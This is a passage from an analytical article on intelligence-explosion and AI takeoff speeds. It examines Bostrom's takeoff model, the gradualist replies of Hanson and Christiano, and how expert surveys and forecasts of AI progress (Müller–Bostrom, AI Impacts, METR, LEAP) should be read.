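The 0.5 matters as much as b because it sets the time scale. The example arbitrarily assumes that the machine's intelligence initially grows at 50% a year. If it grew at 50% a day, the case with b = 0.5 would take 36 days instead of 36 years. Diminishing returns therefore don't rule out a fast takeoff by themselves. Bostrom's remarks about machines that improve at electronic speed concern this constant, and the bottlenecks Thorstad describes, such as factories that take months to build, also affect it. Thorstad's argument about research getting harder is mostly about b.

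The value of b also depends on how one measures intelligence, which was Walsh's point about scales. Bostrom's second case has b = −1, which he bases on the historical growth of computing power, combined with advances in software. He assumes that a roughly constant effort produced this growth. That is wrong for computer chips. Thorstad's figures imply that research effort rose eighteenfold while the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold. Putting those numbers into Bostrom's equation gives a b of about −0.8, and growth would still run away. The mistake about effort therefore matters much less than the choice to let the number of transistors stand for intelligence. If a millionfold increase in transistors makes a machine only several times better at research, b is well above −0.8 and could be above zero.

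### What Bostrom expected

Bostrom is confident about which classes of takeoff are likely, but he gives no numbers. He calls a slow takeoff improbable and writes that if a takeoff happens "it will likely be explosive". At the end of the chapter he says that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely, but that he can't exclude a slow one. He doesn't say how likely a fast takeoff is compared with a moderate one, so his stated expectation allows for a takeoff of several years as well as the hours or days that people often associate with the book.

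He also grants that no change as large as a takeoff has ever happened in months. The closest parallels are the Agricultural Revolution, which took centuries to millennia, and the Industrial Revolution, which took decades to centuries. He thinks the arguments about effort and recalcitrance outweigh this record. In his preface he warns that many of the book's points are probably wrong.

Since then he has said more about how soon superintelligence might arrive than about how long the takeoff would last. In September 2025 he was "quite impressed by the speed" of recent progress, according to *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025). According to Shortform, he agreed in the July 2026 podcast that superintelligence could arrive within a few years, possibly with an intelligence explosion. In a BCG Henderson Institute podcast, he mentioned scenarios in which the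 economy doubles every few months, but as possibilities, not as a forecast.

Some of his recent remarks fit a more gradual takeoff. In an interview with the Swiss news site Watson, *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d'années*, he said that people find it easier to take superintelligence seriously when AI improves from year to year. He contrasted this with a sudden discovery that led to superintelligence very quickly and left people much less time to prepare. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that there may be no single moment of launch, only a continuous process of advances and deployments. The paper's models also let developers pause for months or years between having human-level AI and deploying it fully, which would be impossible if the system had already taken off by itself within hours. But the models are deliberately simple and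 concern when to launch, so they are weak evidence that he has changed his mind about speed. The paper also describes one way a sudden jump could happen. If governments paused AI development while hardware and algorithms kept improving, ending the pause could release an overhang and lead to "explosive advances".

### The gradualist reply

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about fast takeoffs well before Bostrom's book, in a series of blog posts in 2008 and later in a live debate. Hanson doubted that one project could improve itself so quickly that it overtook everyone else. He opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools for making tools improve one another until the company dominates much of the economy. Investors would be sceptical of such a company, and Hanson asked why an AI project should be more believable. He compared it with the plan of Douglas Engelbart,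 the inventor of the computer mouse, to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. Engelbart's inventions spread around the world, but his laboratory did not overtake everyone else.

Hanson's objection is mainly about where the growth happens. If projects copy one another's ideas and buy one another's products, each depends on the rest of the world for most of its progress, so the crossover is very distant for any single project. A feedback loop may still operate, but across the whole economy.

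That loop could be extremely fast. Bostrom quotes Hanson's estimates that the economy took 224,000 years to double among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. Each transition shortened the doubling time by a factor of between 140 and 250. Another transition of that size would shorten it to about two weeks. Bostrom places little weight on this extrapolation, which rests on only three data points. Still, it shows that Hanson, a leading critic of fast takeoffs, is not predicting a calm future.

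Bostrom responds to the point about copying by arguing that the leader's advantage depends on the speed of the takeoff. In his historical examples of technology races, rivals typically trailed by a few months to a few years. The leader would therefore finish a takeoff lasting days before anyone else had begun, while several projects would go through one lasting decades at the same time. This makes the argument somewhat circular, because Hanson doubts a takeoff in days on the grounds that no project could get so far on its own. Resolving this depends on an empirical question about the crossover, which is how much of its own progress an AI project can supply.

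In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the gradualist position a testable definition. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At the current growth rate of about 3% a year, output doubles in a little over twenty years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even the first stage of this "slow" takeoff would be far outside modern experience.

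His main reason is that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse. That system will already be valuable enough for companies to use, and the economy will speed up. In Bostrom's terms, machines start to contribute to the effort long before they reach the human baseline, so the total effort rises gradually, without a sudden jump. This argument disputes the missing insight and the unused overhang, but not the feedback loop. It also implies that AI will transform the economy earlier than it would in a sudden takeoff, because large effects arrive before the most capable machines do.

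Christiano's and Bostrom's meanings of "slow" are easy to confuse. Suppose that machines go from the human baseline to strong superintelligence in the six years from 2040 through 2045, and that world output doubles between 2040 and 2044 and again during 2045. Christiano would call this takeoff slow, but by Bostrom's durations it would be moderate, one of the two outcomes he thought most likely.

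## Surveys that asked experts about an explosion directly

While Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*, he and Müller asked other researchers how likely machines were to far surpass people within two years and within thirty years of first matching them. AI Impacts has asked machine learning researchers similar questions since 2016. The median probability for two years was 10% in the earlier poll and in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. For thirty years, the medians ranged from 50% to 75%.

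### Earlier polls

Müller and Bostrom describe several older polls, most of them about when machines would match people. In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long computers would take to reach adult human intelligence and how great the risk was that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered the risk question called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it "overwhelming". At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of 123 participants thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would.

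In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as people can. As a group, the respondents gave AI a 50% chance of passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030. They gave it the same chance of passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, by 2040, and of doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed 35 people at the Winter Intelligence Conference in Oxford. The median date these respondents gave for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050.

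The 2009 group's dates for machines reaching the level of a nine-year-old and that of a Nobel laureate are fifteen years apart. This suggests that the group expected much slower improvement than in Yudkowsky's picture, where a machine passes through the whole human range in a month or so. But the group was only 21 conference-goers, and they did not answer anonymously. The gap between two group dates may also differ from the gap that any one person expected.

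### A poll of four groups in 2012–13

Müller and Bostrom wanted a larger and more varied sample. Between November 2012 and May 2013, they sent an online questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups.

They started with people who attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most were theorists, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily. They then wrote to the participants of two Oxford conferences on AGI, who mostly did technical work and believed that AI research should return to the goal of general intelligence. The other two groups were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers, and the hundred living AI authors with the most citations. The most-cited authors were mainly senior technical researchers, many of them American.

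The questionnaire defined HLMI as a machine that could work in most professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then assumed that HLMI would exist at some point. They gave the probability that machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would exist within two years of that point, and the probability that it would exist within thirty years. They chose each answer from a menu of percentages in 1% steps.

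| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median, within 2 years | Median, within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 49% | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 10% | 75% |

Every group thought a great leap within two years unlikely. They disagreed much more about a leap within thirty years. The overall median for thirty years was 75%, higher than the median of three of the four groups, because the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies and half of those respondents gave 90% or more. The most-cited authors, who were probably closest to the mainstream of technical research, had a median of 50%, but only 29 of them replied, so a few different answers could have moved it.

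Opinions also varied widely between individuals. The mean probability for the two-year horizon was 19%, almost double the median, because a minority gave much higher probabilities than the rest. For the thirty-year horizon the mean was 62%, below the median, because another minority gave very low ones. The standard deviation for thirty years, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 35 percentage points. This is large, because the maximum on a scale from 0 to 100 is about 50, which occurs when half the respondents answer 0 and half answer 100.

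Some of the low answers may reflect doubt about HLMI itself. In an earlier question about promising research methods, 18% of respondents said that no method would ever contribute to HLMI. They were still asked to assume that HLMI existed and to estimate what would follow. An answer such as a 5% chance of superintelligence is hard to interpret when it comes from one of these respondents.

Müller and Bostrom avoided terms in their definition such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which respondents might associate with a particular camp. They described what a machine could do instead of how intelligent it was. They later thought they should have explained "most", which could mean most kinds of profession or the professions in which most people work.

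Their starting point is close to the human baseline in Bostrom's book, but their endpoint is much lower than his strong superintelligence, because a machine could greatly surpass every individual at most jobs without surpassing humanity's combined ability. They interpreted the results as a low probability of a "fast takeoff", but in the book a fast takeoff lasts days at most, and a takeoff of eighteen months is moderate. The 10% therefore covers every fast takeoff and some moderate ones, so the median respondent's probability of a takeoff within days should be no more than 10%, and may be far lower.

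Müller and Bostrom stressed that they had not aimed for well-founded predictions, and told readers to take the results "with some grains of salt". They also concluded that if experts think superintelligence is likely within a few decades and possibly bad for humanity, people should study its effects before it arrives. That conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figures, since even the 50% from the most-cited authors would be a good reason to study those effects.

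### Who answered the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveyed a narrower population. For the 2016 round, it invited everyone who had published at the 2015 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the main results. The second round, the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022), went to about half of the researchers who had published at the same conferences in 2021. In 2023, AI Impacts added four more publication venues. The 2024 figures below come from Portfolio.hu.

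| Round | People invited | Number invited | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences in 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | Authors at the same conferences in 2021 | About 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | Authors at six venues in 2023 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |

Most of these people develop or study machine learning methods. A philosopher who had studied takeoffs for years would have been invited only if they had also published at one of the venues. In the 2016 round, 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry, with some in both.

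The 2023 survey covered more venues than earlier rounds, which could have made comparisons misleading. Grace and colleagues checked some of the answers and found that authors from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample. Another team ran a follow-up survey in 2019, but AI Impacts warns that much of the data isn't directly comparable because the team changed many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI.

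AI Impacts adapted its definition of HLMI from the 2012–13 poll but made it more demanding, because it feared that people had taken the earlier definition to mean a fairly low level of performance.

### The three questions

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) introduced three questions about an intelligence explosion, and the 2022 and 2023 rounds repeated them word for word.

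One question was about the argument itself, in the short version with a tenfold speed-up in under five years. Respondents rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct" on a five-band scale from "quite unlikely (0-20%)" to "quite likely (81-100%)".

Respondents also estimated the chance that the rate of global technological improvement would rise dramatically, "e.g. by a factor of ten", within two years and within thirty years of HLMI.

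For the remaining question, they estimated the chance of machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" over the same two periods. AI Impacts added that this meant "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper".

Because of the word "cheaper", machines could meet this last condition without becoming more intelligent. Suppose the first HLMI does every job slightly better than a person and at slightly lower cost. If the same machines cost a thousandth as much two years later, they would count as vastly better than people. Respondents who read the question this way should have given a higher probability than they would give to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The two-year median was only 10%, so most respondents either overlooked this possibility or doubted that costs would fall so quickly.

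The question about technology is also loose, because the factor of ten is only an example. A respondent who considers a fivefold increase "dramatic" would count it, and would presumably give a tenfold increase a lower probability.

The argument's condition is that AI systems do nearly all research and development. This could happen while people still do all the plumbing and nursing, and the argument contains no reference to HLMI. The five years therefore need not start when HLMI arrives, and AI Impacts did not give respondents another starting point.

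Many respondents in 2016 must have answered more than one of these questions, unlike in 2023, because the three groups add up to 671 and the round had only 352 respondents. AI Impacts calculated correlations between the answers of those who had received two. The 2016 medians showed the same contrast as those of 2023 between the argument and the two-year figure for superintelligence, so the contrast is unlikely to result from differences between the people who received each question.

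### Results from three rounds

Grace and colleagues compare the medians from the first three rounds. The number of respondents is in brackets.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |
| Dramatic technological speed-up within 2 years of HLMI | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Dramatic technological speed-up within 30 years of HLMI | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
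| Machines vastly better than people within 2 years of HLMI | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| Machines vastly better than people within 30 years of HLMI | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |

The 60% in the last row is for a thirty-year period. The main text of the 2023 paper mistakenly gives the period as 20 years, but the paper's table and chart both have 30, and respondents saw "within thirty years" in the question, which AI Impacts published in full.

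The only median that changed between 2016 and 2023 was the thirty-year figure for machines vastly better than people, which rose from 50% to 60% in 2022 and stayed there. The 2016 value matches the figure from the most-cited authors three years earlier. The comparison is loose because the definitions differ in two ways that have opposite effects. AI Impacts starts counting from a more capable machine, which should raise the answers, but requires machines to become vastly better at all professions instead of most, which should lower them. Still, both groups of technical researchers gave figures well below the 90% from the AGI conferences.

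Respondents thought a dramatic technological speed-up was more likely than vastly superior machines over both periods. They may have expected large numbers of human-level machines to do a great deal of research, or they may have taken "all professions" literally. On the literal reading, a machine that transformed chemistry but was only slightly better than a person at hairdressing would dramatically speed up technology without counting as vastly superior.

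The medians don't show how much respondents disagreed. For the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues also published interquartile ranges, which contain the middle half of the answers. The range for vastly better machines within two years of HLMI was 1% to 25%, so a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. For a dramatic speed-up in global technological progress within the same period, the range was 5% to 50%, so at least a quarter of these researchers gave it a 50% chance or more. Quoting the 20% median as evidence that researchers dismiss the idea leaves out this quarter.

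In the same paper, Grace and colleagues summarised the two-year answers as showing that explosive progress after HLMI is "possible but improbable". That is accurate for two years, but the same survey's median probability of a technological speed-up within thirty years was 80%. They also cited Good and Bostrom for the claim that AI systems will "quickly" become vastly superior to people once HLMI exists. But Good set no time limit, and Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting years was quite possible, so a respondent who answered 1% to the two-year question could still have agreed with either of them.

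In 2016 AI Impacts asked respondents for the most important misunderstandings behind concerns about future AI, and 74 people wrote an answer. Thirteen said that people underestimate how far away AGI is at the current rate of progress, and five said that people wrongly expect sudden or surprising events. More respondents seem to have had timing in mind than suddenness, though so few answers can only hint at this.

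### How opinion on the argument divided

The distribution of answers about the argument itself is available for all three rounds. The 2016 column uses the paper's figures. AI Impacts' later figures for that year differ by one percentage point in two bands.

| How likely the argument is to be broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
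| About even chance (41–60%) | 21% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 20% | 23% |

No more than about a quarter of respondents chose any one band in any round. The median fell in the middle band each time, but only about one in five respondents chose that band in 2016 and 2022, and one in four in 2023. More respondents leaned against the argument than towards it in every round, by 50% to 29% in 2016, 46% to 33% in 2022 and 47% to 29% in 2023.

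The 2016 median was barely "about even chance". In the paper's rounded figures, half of the respondents chose one of the two lowest bands, which put the median on the border between "unlikely" and "about even". If two or three people had answered differently, the median could have been "unlikely", and the contrast with the low two-year figures would have looked smaller.

The distribution of answers changed somewhat even though the medians were stable. The share of respondents who found the argument "likely" rose from 17% to 26% between 2016 and 2022, then fell to 20%. The share who found it "quite likely" fell from 12% to 7%, then rose slightly. Each round had a few hundred respondents, so chance can account for much of this change, and there is no steady trend towards or away from the argument.

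### The claim that 53% expect an explosion

In the 2023 survey, 9%, 20% and 24% of respondents chose the top three bands, a total of 53%. A popular claim is that this 53% think an intelligence explosion is at least 50% likely, but that overstates what they said.

The middle band, "about even chance", starts at 41%, so the 53% would include a researcher who thought the argument only 45% likely to be correct. Because respondents chose bands instead of giving exact figures, the share who put the argument at 50% or more could be anywhere between 29% and 53%. It is probably well above 29%, since many people who choose "about even" presumably mean something close to 50%.

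Respondents also rated an argument rather than estimating the chance of an explosion. The argument is that the loop "could" make technological progress more than ten times faster. A researcher who gives the loop a one-in-five chance of doing this within five years does not expect an explosion, but she can reasonably call the argument "quite likely" to be correct, because a one-in-five chance is enough for "could". The argument also depends on AI systems doing nearly all research and development. Someone who thinks that will never happen can still agree with the argument about what would follow if it did.

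AI Impacts described the equivalent figure for 2022 more carefully, reporting that 54% of respondents chose one of the top three bands and noting that these correspond to a probability above 40%. However, Grace and colleagues come close to the popular version in a caption in the 2023 paper. They write that since 2016 a majority of respondents have thought there is at least about an even chance that technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years of HLMI. The question did not mention HLMI or ask whether the speed-up would happen. The word "majority" is also doubtful for 2016, when the top three bands add up to 50% in the published paper and 51% in the later figures.

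The 53% figure is also subject to sampling error. If the 299 respondents in 2023 were a random sample of AI researchers, the margin of error would be about six percentage points in either direction, so the true share could be below half.

More accurately, 53% of respondents gave the argument more than a 40% chance of being broadly correct. The separate question about technological progress after HLMI is better evidence of how likely an actual speed-up is.

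### What respondents thought about research effort

AI Impacts also asked a question that bears less directly on the feedback loop. Respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with half as much researcher effort. The median answer was 30% less in the 2016 survey and 25% less in the 2022 survey. If progress were proportional to effort, the answer would be 50%, so the median respondent thought that extra researchers bring diminishing returns.

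A rough calculation, which is not part of the survey, shows what this could mean for an explosion. Suppose the rate of progress is proportional to effort raised to the power λ, with everything else held constant. If half the effort gives 75% of the progress, then 0.5^λ = 0.75, and λ is about 0.415. Ten times the effort would then make progress only 2.6 times faster, and making progress ten times faster would take 10^(1/0.415), or about 260, times the effort. The 2016 answer gives a λ of about 0.515, so the same tenfold speedup would take about 90 times the effort.

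Copying a program is much easier than training a scientist, so AI systems might well supply a 260-fold increase in research effort, and the answers don't rule out an explosion. They do suggest that respondents would expect a modest increase in research labour to have a modest effect, which may be one reason the two-year medians are low.

The calculation applies answers about halving research effort to increases of a hundredfold or more, where the relationship between effort and progress could be quite different. It also holds computing power constant, though respondents thought computing mattered more than research effort. In 2016, the median respondent estimated that there would have been 50% less progress if the cost of hardware had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20. In 2022, the median estimate was 60% less. Machines that replaced researchers would help to loosen the constraint of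 limited computing power only if they also made computing cheaper.

In the 2023 round, respondents again ranked researcher effort among the least influential inputs, although Grace and colleagues found that all the inputs mattered substantially. Grace and colleagues also suspected that some respondents had misunderstood the question, because so many answers were 0% or 100%.

### The 2024 round and a later poll

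AI Impacts ran its fourth round in December 2024. According to Portfolio.hu, 2,052 people responded, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

The press coverage focuses on the date of HLMI and the risk of human extinction. Neither Portfolio.hu nor SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives results for the three explosion questions, so it is unclear whether those medians changed. The earlier date for HLMI doesn't show that they did, because the explosion medians stayed the same when that date shifted substantially between 2022 and 2023. Respondents answered before most of the growth in AI-written code at Anthropic that Chan and colleagues describe.

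In October 2026, the publication Cybernews ran a much smaller poll on a related question, as reported in Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll asked 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI about recursive self-improvement, which it described as a system helping to create a better version of itself that can continue the process with little human involvement. About 26% thought this ability already existed, 21% expected it within two years, and 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years. Only 3% said it would never happen.

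These answers are second-hand and come from roughly a third as many people as answered each explosion question in 2023. They also concern whether the loop exists, not how fast it runs. A researcher who believes AI systems already improve themselves may still expect the gains to take decades to build up.

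## Forecasts of faster AI progress and economic growth

Nobody can check the answers to the AI Impacts questions until HLMI exists. Since 2025, researchers have also collected forecasts with fixed dates. These cover how quickly AI will improve before 2029, how capable it will be in 2030, and how fast the American economy will grow up to 2050. The small Cybernews poll of October 2026 also concerned dates, but not how much faster progress would become.

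A forecast for a fixed date such as 2030 is also hard to interpret, because it depends both on when AI systems will be able to do AI research and on how much they will then speed it up. For example, someone certain that an intelligence explosion will start in 2045 should give it no chance of happening by 2030.

### Three years of AI progress in one

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute on whether automating AI research would speed up AI progress (METR, 2025). Eight experts and ten superforecasters took part. Five of the experts had a relevant higher degree or research experience in machine learning, and all eight had some experience of forecasting AI trends. The superforecasters had either finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence agency or done very well on Good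 Judgment Open, a public forecasting website.

METR measured progress by effective compute, which combines computing power with gains in algorithmic efficiency. This measure compares an old model with a new one by how much more computing power the old model's developers would have needed to match the new one with the algorithms of their own time, given about three months to adapt. If the new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. "The same performance" is hard to define for models of very different ability, so METR told forecasters to imagine a panel of experts judging the models' relative economic value.

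The forecasters then estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This would triple the pace of progress, but because effective compute grows by multiplication, the yearly growth factor would be cubed. If, hypothetically, effective compute had grown fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, it would have grown by a factor of 5⁶, or 15,625, over the six years. To grow by the same factor in two years, it would have to grow 125-fold a year.

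The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The deadline is tight, because the two fast years would have to begin by the start of 2027, less than a year and a half after METR published the results. Neither group thought the growth of physical computing power was likely to accelerate much. Both thought the most likely source of a speed-up was post-training, the improvements that developers make to a model after its main training run, for example by teaching it to reason for longer.

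METR also asked for the same probability on the assumption that AI systems had passed certain tests. If they outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians would be 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. This condition more than doubled the superforecasters' estimate but hardly changed the experts'. The experts may have already expected AI to reach that level, or doubted that it would be enough. Their answer to a more demanding condition suggests the second explanation, because they thought a tripling more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

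That last condition is close to the one in Good's argument, and the experts' answer resembles the near-even odds that AI Impacts' respondents gave that argument. But a tripling is a modest version of an intelligence explosion. It would fit a year of progress into four months, whereas Chan and colleagues reserve the term for years of progress in months or less.

The sample also has only eight experts, so two people's answers determine the median. METR warns that some of its summary figures are fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. It adds that some participants may have interpreted the definitions differently.

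### What the participants thought would follow

METR asked about four extreme events as signs of a wider transformation, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. Without assuming anything about AI progress, the median expert gave each event more than an 18% chance, while the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%.

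Experts and superforecasters both gave higher probabilities when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration in effective compute. They raised their estimates by similar proportions, so their forecasts remained far apart. For example, if both doubled their estimates, an expert would go from 18% to 36% and a superforecaster from 0.4% to 0.8%.

In their written explanations, the experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration meant that AGI had arrived, and that AGI would transform energy use. The superforecasters were divided about whether it meant AGI, and they doubted that AGI would have such effects, citing technical and physical barriers and human intervention. So the two groups could nearly agree about the pace of AI progress after month-long research successes and still expect very different effects outside AI.

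### LEAP's question about 2030

The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is much larger. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and technical staff at AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the survey.

In the first wave, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. Panellists then predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each description best matched the state of AI. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress and 28% slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. The first version of the paper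 presented these predicted vote shares as probabilities, but the Institute later changed the wording.

The question concerns how capable AI will be at one date. AI could match the "rapid" description by then through steady progress, without any feedback loop, and an explosion that began in 2031 would come too late to count. Because panellists choose the best match, "rapid" would cover both a world with superintelligence and one that only just met the description.

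Murphy and colleagues conclude that most of the panel rejects AI company leaders' predictions that human-level or superhuman AI will arrive between 2026 and 2029. But opinion within the panel varies a great deal. Across the questions that let people express uncertainty, differences between forecasters account for 51% of the total variation, and individual forecasters' own uncertainty accounts for the other 49%.

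The panel made long-term forecasts again in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median probability of 80% that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

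The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't reach this agreement before 2100. An overall chance of 50% therefore requires a conditional chance of 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. The median expert gives a conditional chance of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so 62.5% falls in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines separate medians, but it matters for the 2030 forecasts. People who don't expect AGI for another thirty years have good reason to doubt rapid progress by 2030, whatever they think of Good's argument.

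Another LEAP question was about the size of AI's effects by 2040, measured on a scale by the statistician Nate Silver. On this scale, electricity is a "technology of the century", agriculture a "technology of the millennium" and the rise of humans a "technology of the epoch". In 2025 experts gave AI, on average, a 32% chance of reaching at least the millennium level. In 2026 they gave it 35%, made up of 24% for the millennium level and 11% for the epoch level. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that, among people who took part in both waves, the average expected level rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, where 8 is the century level.

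In the next wave, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute tied many of its questions about harm to particular scenarios of AI progress, to help estimate how much risk rapid progress would add. According to its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, both experts and superforecasters thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050.

### What LEAP asked about AI research

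The Forecasting Research Institute devoted a survey wave in November and December 2025 to AI research and development. Its report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, explains that the questions were meant to draw out views on how AI-driven improvements to AI might lead to an explosion of capabilities. The published results cover possible signs of such a process, such as better programming systems and companies that need fewer employees.

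On LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, so the median expert's forecast for this test was far too low.

The median expert also expected top AI companies' value per employee to rise from $14.2 million in late 2025 to $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by the end of 2040, growing about 7% a year until 2030 and 5% a year after that. If AI systems did more and more of the research and each improvement sped up the next, one might expect this growth to speed up over time. These forecasts are weak evidence, because share prices depend on interest rates and on what investors already expect, and some panellists thought the 2025 valuations were a bubble.

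Experts also forecast some bigger changes. The median expert gave an even chance that at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion or more by the end of 2032. The median expert also expected the capacity of the world's hyperscale data centres, the largest class, to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, or about 17% a year. That growth would provide more computing power for AI research, but the forecast doesn't show whether the research would speed itself up.

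The 2026 wave gives a more direct measure of how fast experts expected AI to progress. METR's time horizon is the length of software task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave a 50% chance of eight hours by 2030.

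These answers imply doubling times that the Institute did not publish. An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months is about 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months. An increase from 3.4 to 8 hours is also about 1.2 doublings, but the median expert allowed three to four years for it, or one doubling every two and a half to three and a quarter years.

| Forecast by the median expert | Increase in the 80% horizon | Implied doubling time |
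|---|---|---|
| April to December 2026 | 1.5 to 3.4 hours | 7 months |
| End of 2026 to 2030 | 3.4 to 8 hours | 29 to 39 months |

Taken literally, the experts' forecasts imply that progress on this measure would slow by a factor of four or more after 2026, just as AI systems were becoming more useful in AI research. The superforecasters' medians were 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2028, which imply a smaller slowdown. Some panellists may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on computing power. But the Institute asked about the two horizons in separate questions, and many people probably chose a plausible year without working out the growth rate it implied. Their answers are therefore weak evidence that experts have considered a feedback loop and rejected it.

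### Economic growth if AI progress is rapid

Economists might be better placed than AI researchers to predict how very capable machines would affect the rest of the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists and four other groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample contained 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Most of the results combine the industry and policy professionals as "AI experts".

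Karger and colleagues' survey took eight hours on average, and about 3% of the economists and AI experts they contacted completed it. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less cited than the invited economists as a whole. Reweighting their answers for experience and region had little effect on the results.

Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people could at the time of the survey, but companies did not need to have adopted it. Participants then estimated the probability that a panel of experts would judge each description the best overall match, with the three probabilities adding up to 100%.

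| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student; do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; drive a taxi anywhere a person can | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks; shorten years of research to months or even days | 14.0% |

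Every group considered the rapid scenario the least likely. Superforecasters gave it an average probability of 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%. The economists' 14% can't be compared directly with LEAP's 23%, because LEAP's figure is a predicted share of votes.

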